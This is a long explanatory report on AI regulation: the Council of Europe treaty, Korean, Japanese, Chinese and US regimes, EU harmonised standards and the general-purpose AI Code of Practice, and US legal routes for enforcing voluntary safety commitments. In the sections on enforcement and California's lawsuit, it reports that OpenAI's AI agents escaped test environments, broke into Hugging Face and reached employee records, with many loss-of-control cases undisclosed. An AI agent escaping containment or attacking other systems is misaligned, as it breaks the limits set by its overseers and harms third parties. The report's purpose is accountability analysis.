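The treaty's enforcement is weaker than the AI Act's. Each state must set up independent oversight at home and, within two years of joining, report to a conference of all the treaty's parties. If two states disagree about what the treaty requires, they negotiate. The treaty creates no international court and imposes no fines.

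Stoyanova argues that a treaty's general wording does not necessarily make its obligations weak. The European Court of Human Rights often consults other treaties when it interprets the European Convention on Human Rights, and its judgments bind the states involved. The AI treaty could therefore influence a ruling on, for example, a government's use of facial recognition. This is plausible, but a suitable case would first have to reach the court.

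The treaty is not yet in force because it needs five ratifications, including at least three from Council of Europe member states. By September 2026 it had 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan, but only the EU had ratified it. The Council of Europe's *Recent Changes for Treaties* (2026) records a second ratification, by Bosnia and Herzegovina, on 28 October. No others had followed by late November.

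The treaty needs three more ratifications, and at least two must come from member states of the Council, since the EU is not one. It will enter into force three to four months after the last of these. If all three arrived in December 2026, the treaty would take effect on 1 April 2027.

The Council of Europe's *Framework Convention Marks Two Years* (2026) calls the convention the first "legally binding" international treaty on AI and describes the EU as its first party. "Legally binding" is accurate for this type of document, but nobody has to carry out the convention's obligations yet. Under general treaty law, a country that has signed should avoid actions that would defeat the treaty's purpose, which is a much narrower duty than complying with it.

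### South Korea, Japan and China

Three Asian countries with large AI industries have taken very different approaches:

| | Main duties on companies | Penalties | Main regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Notify users, label AI-generated content, manage the risks of high-impact AI | Fines of up to 30 million won (about $20,000) | Ministry of Science and ICT |
| Japan | Cooperate with government AI policy | None | No dedicated regulator; the AI Strategy Headquarters coordinates policy |
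| China | Control content, label it, and register certain public services | Suspension of the service, and fines under other laws | Cyberspace Administration of China, with other agencies |

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026 and is the closest of the three to the EU's. Its "high-impact" category includes AI systems used in health care, hiring and loan decisions. Companies that provide such systems must manage risks, arrange human oversight, keep records and, as far as technically possible, explain results. Developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing power have additional safety duties. Large foreign companies without a Korean office must appoint a representative in the country.

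The Korean law does not ban any uses of AI, and its fines are capped at 30 million won, a tiny amount compared with the EU's. The ministry also announced a grace period of at least a year before it would impose any fines. It can order a company to stop or correct a violation, but the fine for ignoring the order has the same cap. Fines that small would hardly matter to a large developer that cared only about money. The law may still influence companies that want good relations with the government or fear the publicity of an official order.

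Japan's AI promotion law, which parliament passed in May 2025, goes further in this direction. It mainly requires the government to support AI research and use, adopt a national plan and prepare guidelines consistent with international norms. Companies must cooperate with government measures, but they face no penalty under this law if they refuse. The government can investigate cases in which AI has harmed people's rights and give the companies involved guidance or advice. The law is therefore formally hard law, but its effect on companies resembles that of soft law. Other Japanese laws, such as those on privacy and copyright, continue to apply to AI and carry penalties.

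China regulates AI through a series of narrow binding rules rather than one comprehensive law, including rules on recommendation algorithms in 2022, on synthetic media in 2023 and on generative AI services later that year. Providers of generative AI to the Chinese public must use lawfully obtained training data and prevent their systems from producing prohibited content. Providers whose services could influence public opinion must also complete a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the authorities. Since September 2025, providers have also had to label AI-generated content visibly and in the file's metadata.

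Regulators can suspend a service that breaks these rules, and a company may face large fines under China's cybersecurity and data protection laws. For a company that depends on the Chinese market, losing access could be worse than a fine. But not all strict rules protect users. The generative AI rules require content to uphold "core socialist values", which helps the state control speech. They also largely exempt systems that companies develop but do not offer to the public.

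### The US federal government

The United States has no general federal AI statute. Existing federal laws, such as those on discrimination and consumer protection, apply to companies that use AI, and Congress has passed a few narrow laws on AI. The Take It Down Act of 2025, for example, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. Platforms must remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. Unlike the EU's new ban, the act does not cover the AI systems that make the images.

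An executive order can direct federal agencies, but the next president can cancel it immediately. A 2023 order from President Biden required developers of the most powerful AI models to share safety test results with the government. President Trump revoked it on returning to office in January 2025.

Most AI-specific duties therefore come from the states, and the Trump administration and its allies in Congress have repeatedly tried to override them. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing many state AI laws. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. Supporters then failed to attach a similar measure to the annual defence bill.

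In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to identify laws it considered too burdensome. States with those laws could lose some broadband funding. The order did not cancel any state law, because only Congress, the courts or the state itself can do that. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a national law that would override many state rules. Congress has not enacted one, so state AI laws continue to apply.

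Supporters of a national law argue that 50 sets of rules would be expensive to follow, especially for small companies. This is a good argument for replacing state laws with a federal law, but a much weaker argument for blocking state laws while Congress passes nothing comparable.

### Which voluntary ideas became duties?

Several ideas from the OECD's principles are now in the AI Act, which requires human oversight, transparency, robustness and traceable records for high-risk systems. Companies will not have to meet these requirements until December 2027 at the earliest. If a bank refuses someone a loan, for example, the Act gives the applicant a right to a clear explanation of the part a high-risk system played in the decision, whereas the OECD asks for an explanation only "where feasible and useful".

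The AI Act also protects whistleblowers, an idea the EU adopted from professional codes such as IEEE's. It extends the EU's whistleblower protection to people who report breaches of the Act. Unlike IEEE's code, the Act binds employers, who can face legal consequences for punishing those people.

The law requires providers of high-risk systems to look for bias and reduce it, but leaves them to decide which definition of fairness to use, subject to discrimination law.

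The law has made less progress on compensating victims. The European Commission proposed a directive in 2022 that would have made it easier to sue over harm caused by AI, then withdrew it in 2025. The EU's revised product liability rules cover software, but they deal with harm such as injury and damaged property, so an applicant denied a loan because of biased software would need to use another law. The AI Act also leaves environmental sustainability largely to voluntary codes of conduct, which it encourages companies to adopt. The OECD's due diligence guidance recommends consulting the people an AI system will affect, but the Act does not generally require providers to do so.

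Lawmakers can also weaken a duty after enacting it. The original AI Act required providers and deployers to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff knew enough about AI. Since July 2026 they have had to take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, but do not have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

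## How do standards and codes of practice gain legal force in the European Union?

Voluntary documents supply much of the technical detail that the EU AI Act leaves out. Harmonised standards cover high-risk AI systems, while codes of practice cover general-purpose models and the labelling of AI-generated content. A company can legally ignore these documents if it meets the Act's requirements in some other way.

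### How a standard becomes harmonised

The EU has regulated physical products like this since 1985. Its laws set out essential requirements, for example that a toy must not poison a child, and European standards describe in detail how to meet them. For the AI Act, the standards come from CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations whose members are national standards bodies. In a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the European Commission described how the process works:

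1. The Commission sends CEN and CENELEC a formal request that lists the legal requirements to cover. It made its first AI request in May 2023, before the EU had adopted the Act, and revised it in 2025.
2. A joint committee called JTC 21 writes a draft. Its experts join through their national standards bodies. Commission officials attend as advisers but do not write the text or vote.
3. CEN and CENELEC hold a public enquiry, in which anyone with an interest can comment on the draft through a national body.
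4. The national bodies hold a formal vote on the final text. If it passes, CEN and CENELEC publish the standard.
5. The Commission checks the standard against the Act and its own request. It looks, for example, at whether the wording leaves room for arbitrary choices and whether someone else could repeat the tests and get the same result.
6. If the Commission is satisfied, it cites the standard in the Official Journal, where the EU publishes its laws.

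The citation creates a presumption of conformity, which means that anyone who follows the standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. According to the European Commission, the burden of proof then shifts to the public authorities.

Suppose a company that sells loan-scoring software to banks follows a harmonised standard on quality management. Its procedures are then presumed to meet the AI Act's requirements for quality management, and a regulator that thinks they are inadequate has to prove it, for instance with evidence that staff never follow them. A competitor that designed its own procedures would have to persuade the regulator that they meet the requirements. The presumption would not help the company show that its software is accurate, because a quality-management standard does not cover accuracy.

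The European Parliament and member states can object to a standard even after the Commission has cited it. The Commission then decides whether to keep the citation, restrict it or withdraw it.

### EN 18286, the first harmonised AI standard

The Commission asked for standards in ten areas, from risk management to cybersecurity. JTC 21 missed the original deadline of April 2025 and an extended deadline in August, according to Marcelin's *AI Act – Implementation timeline* (2026), a research note for the European Parliament. These delays were one of the EU's main reasons for postponing the high-risk rules.

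Smith's *Navigating the AI Act standards maze* describes the committee as the largest that anyone in the field had seen, with hundreds of experts from 35 countries and heated debates about working methods and who could take part. Commission officials reviewed all the draft standards in February 2025 and found weaknesses in how detailed the requirements were, how the standards fitted together and what each one covered.

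In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC decided to speed up their work on AI standards. *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* says that a small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts. A standard that did well in its public enquiry could also skip the formal vote, and JTC 21 would then deal with any comments from the enquiry in the next version.

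This shortcut saves time but makes the enquiry less useful. CEN and CENELEC could publish a standard without correcting a mistake that a consumer group had pointed out. The Commission could refuse to cite the standard, but it would be under pressure to accept it because companies had already waited years for it.

EN 18286, on quality management, was the first of the standards to complete the process. CEN and CENELEC planned to start its public enquiry within weeks of the October decision. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) says that experts from ANEC, a European consumer organisation, contributed from the beginning. The standard was published in July.

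The Commission cited EN 18286 in October. According to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, it did so through Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, and the standard became applicable on 14 October, after the decision appeared in the Official Journal. *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*, on the Spanish engineering site Ingenieros.es, reports that the Commission announced the citation on 19 October.

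The citation matters mainly for Article 17 of the Act, on quality management, where there had been some doubt about whether the presumption could apply. In its 2025 request, the European Commission described the presumption as covering Articles 9 to 15. Smith, in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, wrote while the standard was still a draft that it would "hopefully" confer a presumption for Article 17. By citing a standard written for that article, the Commission has indicated that it thinks the presumption applies.

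EN 18286 covers one of the ten areas, and the duties it supports do not apply until December 2027, so CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* exaggerates when it says "This standard changes everything". The loan-software company now has an agreed way to organise its testing, but no harmonised standard yet describes how to check its data for bias or measure its software's accuracy.

JTC 21 was still developing the other requested standards in October 2026. Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, counts 18 JTC 21 documents published and 35 in development. These include a technical report on environmentally sustainable AI and a standard on the skills of professional AI ethicists, but only EN 18286 gives companies a presumption of conformity under the AI Act.

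If the standards bodies fail to produce adequate standards, the AI Act allows the Commission to write "common specifications" itself. The Commission told the Ombudsman in February 2026 that it was not planning to do this, but would reconsider if it had to reject a finished standard.

### Why ISO/IEC 42001 was not enough

The EU prefers to use international standards where it can, and ISO/IEC 42001 had been available since December 2023. But the Commission ruled it unsuitable for Article 17 because of "foundational differences" between the two texts in the meaning of risk and the purpose of the management systems they describe.

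Under ISO/IEC 42001, a company considers risks to its own objectives as well as to other people, and decides how much of each to accept. The AI Act addresses risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. A quality-management system under Article 17 is meant to ensure that the company complies with the Act, whatever risks its managers would accept.

If the loan-software company's managers accept a ten-point gap in error rates between ethnic groups, the company therefore also needs procedures for checking whether that gap is compatible with the Act and for fixing the software if it isn't.

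CEN adopted ISO/IEC 42001 as a European standard in March 2026, but that did not make it a harmonised standard, so a certificate alone gives a company no presumption of conformity. A company certified to ISO/IEC 42001 can still reuse many of its records when it adopts EN 18286.

### Should private bodies decide questions of rights?

In *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), the legal scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius criticised the Commission's plan to use standards. They argued that much of the real rule-making would happen in the standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC. Companies could in theory interpret the law themselves, but most would follow the standards because that would be cheaper and safer. The two scholars also objected that CEN and CENELEC had little experience with fundamental rights and that the European Parliament would be unable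 to veto their standards.

The objection is stronger for AI than for most products. Engineers can test how much weight a lift cable will hold, but no test can determine how many creditworthy people a bank should be allowed to refuse wrongly. Gornet and Maxwell (2024), in *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards*, describe harmonised standards and the CE mark as long-established tools for product safety. The AI Act now also uses them to protect fundamental rights. According to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence*, the standards bodies have to make "broader discretionary choices" about protecting those rights, as well as technical ones.

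The Commission's main reply is that it controls the process, because it decides what to request and a standard has no legal effect under the Act until the Commission agrees to cite it. It also argues that companies need to be involved because they have the technical knowledge and will be the main users of the standards.

This is a good answer to the charge that private bodies can make law by themselves, but it is less convincing on the choices within a standard. The Commission accepts that it cannot interfere with the technical content of a standard that meets the legal requirements, and a requirement such as "appropriate" accuracy allows many different limits. JTC 21 could choose a lenient or a strict limit, and the Commission might have no legal reason to reject either.

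The Commission also points to support for groups that represent the public. Each year the EU gives ANEC about €1.37 million for its work on standards of all kinds, and the European Trade Union Confederation €366,000. Small Business Standards, which represents smaller companies, leads the JTC 21 working group responsible for quality management. These groups therefore have some influence over the drafts, but they find the work slow and expensive, and the Commission acknowledges that a lack of skills and awareness also holds them back.

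### What the Court of Justice has decided

Two rulings by the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, have made it harder to treat harmonised standards as purely private documents.

In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the Court of Justice ruled that a harmonised standard forms part of EU law once the Commission has published its reference in the Official Journal. The Court could therefore interpret the standard at issue, even though a private organisation had written it. The case arose after a youth centre in Dublin cracked because the crushed stone under it contained pyrite, a mineral that can make the stone swell. The Irish builder sued the supplier, and the Irish Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice about the European standard for that kind of stone.

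The ruling meant that courts could interpret standards authoritatively, although it did not make standards compulsory. It also emphasised the Commission's duty to monitor the standards bodies and check their work. The Commission says it responded by revising its requests and issuing guidance for the officials who check standards. It also started citing standards in the part of the Official Journal reserved for legislation.

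In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), two non-profit organisations asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, mostly on toys. The Commission refused because the standards were under copyright. The Court ruled that an overriding public interest justified disclosure, since people should have free access to the law. The Commission now accepts that it must disclose harmonised standards that form part of EU law. An applicant who suspects a loan-software company of poor quality management should therefore be able to ask the Commission for EN 18286 instead of buying it.

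The ruling does not help someone who wants to influence a standard while JTC 21 is still writing it, because the public gains a right to read the standard only after the committee has made its choices. The Commission argues that drafts, agendas and minutes have no legal effect, so they are not part of EU law and the public has no similar right to see them.

### The Ombudsman's inquiry

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025 that a few large companies dominated the work on AI standards. It wanted the Commission to publish the affiliations of JTC 21's experts, along with the committee's minutes and working documents, and to ensure that consultants named the clients they represented.

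The Commission replied that it could not say who employed the experts, because its internal platform lists only the national body that appointed each of them. It cited a 2025 questionnaire in which civil society groups, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of the experts in JTC 21. This is weak evidence against the complaint, because the full results require a login and an "independent" expert could be a consultant who works for AI companies.

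The Commission also rejected applying the rules for its own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest, because this would exclude AI companies and deprive the committee of their expertise. That is a reasonable objection to banning conflicts of interest, but not to disclosing them, since an engineer from a large AI company could do the same work if the public knew who the employer was. The Commission's other objection is that disclosure could harm the commercial interests of the standards bodies, which earn money from selling documents. This may justify keeping drafts private, but a list of employers seems unlikely to reduce sales.

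The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, pressed the Commission further in an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026). She noted that the Court had not decided whether the public interest could also require disclosure of minutes and lists of participants.

The European Ombudsman closed the inquiry on 25 November. According to her case record, she found no maladministration, so the complaint's main claim against the Commission failed. But *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (European Ombudsman, 2026) reports that she asked for more openness in how the standards bodies develop AI standards, a request that does not bind the Commission.

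The Commission proposed reforms to the standardisation system in October to make it faster and give smaller companies more representation, according to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026). These aims may conflict, since small organisations need time to read and respond to drafts.

### The duties on general-purpose models

Article 53 of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document how they built and tested their models, give useful information to companies that build products on them, have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of free, open-source models are exempt from the first two requirements unless the model poses a systemic risk.

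A systemic risk is a risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Under Article 55, the provider of such a model must also evaluate it, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect it from theft and tampering.

No harmonised standards exist for these duties, and by October 2026 the Commission had not asked anyone to write them. It relies instead on the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025. Independent experts wrote the Code after consulting about 1,000 participants, including model developers, academics and civil society groups. The Commission and the member states endorsed it three weeks later. It has three chapters:

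| Chapter | Legal duty behind it | Whom it concerns | Example of what signatories do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Article 53: document the model and inform companies that build on it | Providers of general-purpose models, with an exception for many open-source ones | Fill in a standard form about the model and keep it up to date |
| Copyright | Article 53: have a copyright policy | All providers of general-purpose models | Respect instructions on websites that tell automated programs not to collect their content |
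| Safety and Security | Article 55: evaluate the model, reduce risks, report incidents, protect the model | Only providers of models with systemic risk | Decide in advance what level of risk is acceptable and test the model against it |

The Code does not cover the summary of training data, for which the Commission published a separate template.

The Safety and Security chapter is the longest and most demanding. Signatories must write a safety framework that explains how they will assess and control systemic risks. They must consider four risks in particular: loss of human control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They must also report incidents by set deadlines, such as five days for a first report about a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model, and two days if the model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure.

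Signatories to the Code also commit to defining who is responsible for systemic risk. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report published by DG CNECT, the Commission's digital department, analyses this commitment. A signatory has to assign four roles: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. At a large developer, a board committee might oversee the risks and the head of research might own those of a new model. A chief risk officer would monitor how the research team handled them, and internal auditors would check whether the arrangement worked. The company also has to give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power.

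This separation is useful because the head of research may want to release the model quickly. A risk officer who reports to someone else can object more easily. But the Code cannot guarantee that senior managers will listen.

### What signing changes

A signatory can use the Code to show how it meets its legal duties. The Commission says it will concentrate on whether signatories follow the Code, which gives them a clearer idea of what regulators will ask. The Commission must also take commitments under the Code into account when setting fines.

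Only a harmonised standard gives a presumption of conformity with the AI Act. If a loan-software company follows EN 18286, a regulator has to show that its quality management is inadequate. A model developer that follows the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice does not have the same protection, so the AI Office could accept that the developer had kept its commitments and still question whether it had met Article 55 of the Act.

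The first list of signatories to the Code, from August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI, which develops the Grok models, signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. None of the large Chinese developers was on the list.

Meta must still comply with Articles 53 and 55 where they apply to its models, and xAI must still meet the legal duties covered by the two chapters it rejected. A provider that does not follow the Code must show the Commission that it has "alternative adequate means of compliance". In guidelines from July 2025, the Commission suggested that such providers compare their measures with the Code's and explain the differences. It also warned that it might send non-signatories more requests for information, because it would know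 less about how they complied.

A developer that does not want to use the Code's documentation form could keep the same information in its own database and show the AI Office where to find each item. A different approach to safety would be harder to defend. A developer that wanted to replace the Code's tests for dangerous biological knowledge with its own, for example, would need evidence that its tests were good enough.

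The Code can therefore influence companies that never signed it. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, describes the choice as signing the Code or "complying with its three chapters another way". A non-signatory is legally bound by the Act, not by the chapters, but it will probably spend much of its time explaining why it departs from them.

This gives the Code more force than a promise, but critics can reasonably ask whether the companies it concerns had too much influence over it. Developers took part in the drafting and could threaten not to sign if they disliked the result. Meta complained instead that the experts had used a supposedly voluntary document to add to the law. The legal duties limit both problems, because the AI Office could still enforce Article 55 if a chapter were weak, and a company that thinks a measure goes beyond the Act can decline to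 sign and defend its own approach.

The EU uses a similar arrangement for AI-generated content. Article 50 of the Act requires providers of generative AI to mark their output in a form that software can detect, and requires deployers to disclose deepfakes, meaning realistic fake images, audio or video. The Commission has organised the drafting of a voluntary code on how to do this. A company can use another technique, but it must still mark its output. For certain systems on the market before August 2026, the marking duty took effect on 2 December.

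### Enforcement since August 2026

According to Mätzler, the AI Office's supervision was very cooperative until 2 August 2026, when it gained the power to demand documents and evaluate models. In Mätzler's view, the first formal requests for information, sent on 24 August, show that the office expects companies to have used the preceding year to prepare. By then, a provider should have worked out whether its model posed a systemic risk, written its documentation and appointed a representative in the EU if it needed one. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55.

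A shortage of staff could limit what the office does with the answers. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that the unit responsible for evaluating models had 36 people. The companies it deals with employ thousands and release new models every few months. The unit can examine a few models closely, but for most it will have to rely on the companies' reports of their own tests.

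The AI Office has set up a complaint tool, a channel for whistleblowers and another for companies that build products on general-purpose models. These could reveal problems that a developer left out of its documents. For example, an employee might know that the developer skipped a test, or a company using the model might notice that it behaves differently from its description. The office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support its testing.

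The AI Office does not appear to have fined anyone yet. Its most important cases so far are the investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents hacked other companies. OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July, shortly before the office gained the power to enforce the rules, so it could not have compelled OpenAI to hand over documents at the time.

OpenAI and Anthropic had both signed the whole Code but still faced an investigation. The cases could show how much signing protects a company under investigation. If the office finds that a company followed the Safety and Security chapter and still failed to meet Article 55, other developers will have less reason to rely on the Code. If it treats a broken commitment as strong evidence of a breach of the Act, signing will become a more serious decision.

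## Outside the EU, how can a company be held to a voluntary code?

The United States has no federal equivalent of the EU AI Act, so anyone who wants to hold an American developer to a voluntary code has to rely on state AI laws or on general rules, most of them much older than AI, about honesty, care and contracts.

| Legal route | Who can use it | What they have to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Safety-framework law | A state attorney general | The developer broke its own framework or misled people about it |
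| Consumer protection | Regulators and some customers | A misleading claim that mattered to customers |
| Negligence | People who suffered harm | Carelessness that caused the harm |
| Safe harbour | The company, as a defence | It followed a recognised standard |
| Contract | The other party | A broken term and, for damages, a loss |
| Investor protection | Regulators and shareholders | A misleading statement that mattered to investors |

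### Laws that make developers follow their own frameworks

California's SB 53, in effect since 1 January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a frontier safety framework, a policy like Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. The law applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, ten times the level at which the EU presumes a systemic risk, but only those with annual revenue above $500 million have to publish a framework.

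In the framework, the developer has to explain how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, such as an incident that kills more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. It also has to cover security, outside evaluation and the use of recognised standards. The developer chooses its own risk thresholds and safeguards. If it materially changes the framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons for the change.

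To win a case, California's attorney general has to show that the developer broke its own framework or made a materially false or misleading statement about its risks or compliance. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. A developer that promised outside testing for biological risks and then skipped it could face a penalty, even though the law did not require that test.

An early dispute showed how much depends on the wording of a developer's framework. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing its GPT-5.3-Codex model. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's framework called for special safeguards against behaviour such as deception and sabotage in models with high cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project said the model had reached that risk level but lacked the safeguards. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework,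 but accepted that the wording was "ambiguous".

Courts often interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that wrote it. SB 53 contains no such rule, so a developer may benefit from its own unclear drafting. The penalty for a violation is also small, at 0.2% of one year's revenue for a company with revenue of $500 million and a far smaller share for OpenAI. As of early December 2026, California does not appear to have announced any penalty under SB 53.

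New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after negotiating amendments that brought it close to California's SB 53, with the same thresholds for computing power and revenue. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents under SB 53. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, down from the $10 million and $30 million the legislature first approved.

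Companies can also challenge disclosure laws in court. xAI sued over a different California law that requires developers to disclose information about their training data, arguing that it would destroy trade secrets (Bloomberg Government, *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law*, 2025). SB 53 is less vulnerable to that argument because it lets developers remove trade secrets from what they publish.

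### When a broken promise is deceptive

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, can act against deceptive claims by most companies. It has to show that a claim or omission was likely to mislead reasonable consumers and was material, meaning likely to affect their choices, but it doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive. Most states have similar laws.

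Specific promises are legally riskier than vague ones. If a developer advertises that outside experts test every model before release, and nobody outside the company tested the latest one, the claim is false. A court would probably treat "we are committed to safety" as too vague to mislead anyone. Promises about the future are also harder to challenge, because a company may have meant what it said and later changed its mind.

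Kasky v. Nike shows how consumer protection law can apply to a voluntary code. Marc Kasky, an activist, sued Nike in 1998 under California's Unfair Competition Law, alleging that the company had made false statements about working conditions in its suppliers' factories while defending its labour practices. In 2002 the California Supreme Court ruled that these statements could count as commercial speech, which has less constitutional protection than political speech. Nike settled the next year for $1.5 million, so no court decided whether the statements were false.

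Kasky did not have to show that Nike had harmed him personally. California voters changed that in 2004, and private plaintiffs must now have lost money or property because of the unfair practice. Someone who merely reads a developer's safety framework and finds that it is untrue would struggle to sue, but the state attorney general still can.

The FTC also has limited power to punish a first offence. It usually has to obtain an order against the company, and can then seek fines if the company breaks the order. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 after the FTC accused it of violating a 2012 privacy order.

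### California's suit against OpenAI

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, applying consumer-protection law to the company's statements about safety. The suit centres on the July attack on Hugging Face, which involved about 700 AI agents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The state brought its claims under the Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and under public nuisance law, which covers interference with rights that a community shares.

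The California Attorney General's deception claim centers on OpenAI's public assurances. The state alleges that OpenAI described its test environments as secure and closely monitored, but ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped in the weeks before the attack. It also accuses OpenAI of breaking its own internal policies. These are stronger grounds than a broken promise about the future because they concern whether OpenAI accurately described what it was already doing.

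The number of incidents could also matter. Xinhua reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 cases where it had lost control of agents during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27. Stanciuc (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*, adds that some agents reached other organisations' employee records, including names, addresses and dates of birth.

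California could win the nuisance claim even if OpenAI had never published anything about safety, so winning on that claim alone would be little evidence that voluntary commitments are enforceable.

California wants the court to order changes at OpenAI, make it give up profits from the alleged violations and impose a penalty of $2,500 per violation on each of the two defendants. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each defendant, the penalties would total only $400,000. They would be much larger if the court counted every misleading communication. California courts counted violations that way in an earlier case about pelvic mesh implants, and Johnson & Johnson faced a penalty of $302 million.

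The complaint's title page does not list SB 53 among the grounds for the suit. The law may not apply well to the attack, because many of its incident-reporting duties depend on death, injury or a catastrophic risk. An attack that only exposed data might not trigger those duties.

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. He also pointed to stronger safeguards and to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published since the attack, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). These steps may affect what the court orders. But if OpenAI misled the public about its testing, similar problems at its competitors would not make its statements true.

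Other states are using similar laws. Boone reports that at least eight were already suing OpenAI over harm allegedly caused by ChatGPT. Florida's suit, filed in June, seeks up to $10,000 per violation and includes claims of deceptive practices, negligence and fraudulent misrepresentation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026).

Florida's case may also test a specific voluntary commitment. According to TokenFeed's *Florida sues OpenAI for building something that works too well*, the state alleges that OpenAI devoted only 1% to 2% of its computing power to safety instead of the 20% it had promised. But OpenAI's July 2023 pledge covered only 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years for research on controlling superintelligent AI. That is much less than 20% of everything it has acquired since,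 and the four years do not end until July 2027.

### Negligence and the limits of industry custom

A person who sues for negligence has to prove that the company owed them a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused them harm. A voluntary code can help show what reasonable care involves. If a widely used standard recommends isolating dangerous agents from the internet and a developer doesn't, the victim can cite the standard as evidence of carelessness. A developer that followed the standard can cite it as evidence of care.

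Following the custom of an industry isn't a complete defence, because a whole industry can be careless. The classic American case is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). Two tugboats lost their barges in a storm off the east coast. The tugs had no working radios, so their crews missed the weather warnings. Most tug companies did not supply radios at the time, but the court held the tugs' owners liable because a radio was a cheap and obvious precaution.

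The judge in that case, Learned Hand, later expressed reasonable care as a formula. A company is negligent if it doesn't take a precaution whose cost, *B*, is less than *P* × *L*, the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. Suppose a developer could isolate its test agents properly for $2 million, and that without this precaution there is a 5% chance that the agents will escape and cause $100 million of damage. The expected loss is $5 million, so the developer should pay for the isolation even if none of its competitors does. Courts rarely have such precise figures, and nobody has reliable probabilities for many of the risks from advanced AI.

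American courts often allow a company's own policy as evidence, but breaking that policy does not automatically amount to negligence. If it did, a company with strict rules would be easier to sue than one with lax rules or none.

Some plaintiffs also claim negligent undertaking. Under this theory, a company that takes on a task to protect others must perform it with reasonable care, and can be liable if its carelessness increases the danger or if people are hurt because someone relied on the company to do the task. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) includes this claim alongside product liability and ordinary negligence. The theory fits cases where a developer promises to monitor its models and does so badly, but it would be harder to use against a developer that never offered to monitor them.

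Since January 2026, California law has barred a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in its defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) describes how a legal charity relied on this rule when it sued OpenAI under the state's computer crime law. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

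Plaintiffs still have to prove what went wrong, which can be difficult with AI. The National Law Review notes that traditional tests for defective design depend on identifying a feature that the maker could have designed differently, but developers may be unable to trace a particular output to a specific piece of programming. American courts also generally reject negligence claims for purely financial losses, so someone wrongly refused a loan would usually need to rely on discrimination or consumer-credit law instead.

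A negligence case can affect people well beyond those involved. The parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI in 2025 for negligence and product liability, and under the Unfair Competition Law. Hyperdimensional's *For All Issues So Triable* points out that the court order they sought, which included mandatory age verification, would amount to public policy. A judge who granted the order would set a standard for millions of users based on the evidence from one case.

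### Safe harbours in Texas and Colorado

A safe harbour protects a company from liability, or gives it a defence, if it followed a named standard. Ohio has offered one for cybersecurity since 2018. A company sued there over a data breach can defend itself by showing that its security programme reasonably conformed to a recognised framework, such as NIST's cybersecurity framework.

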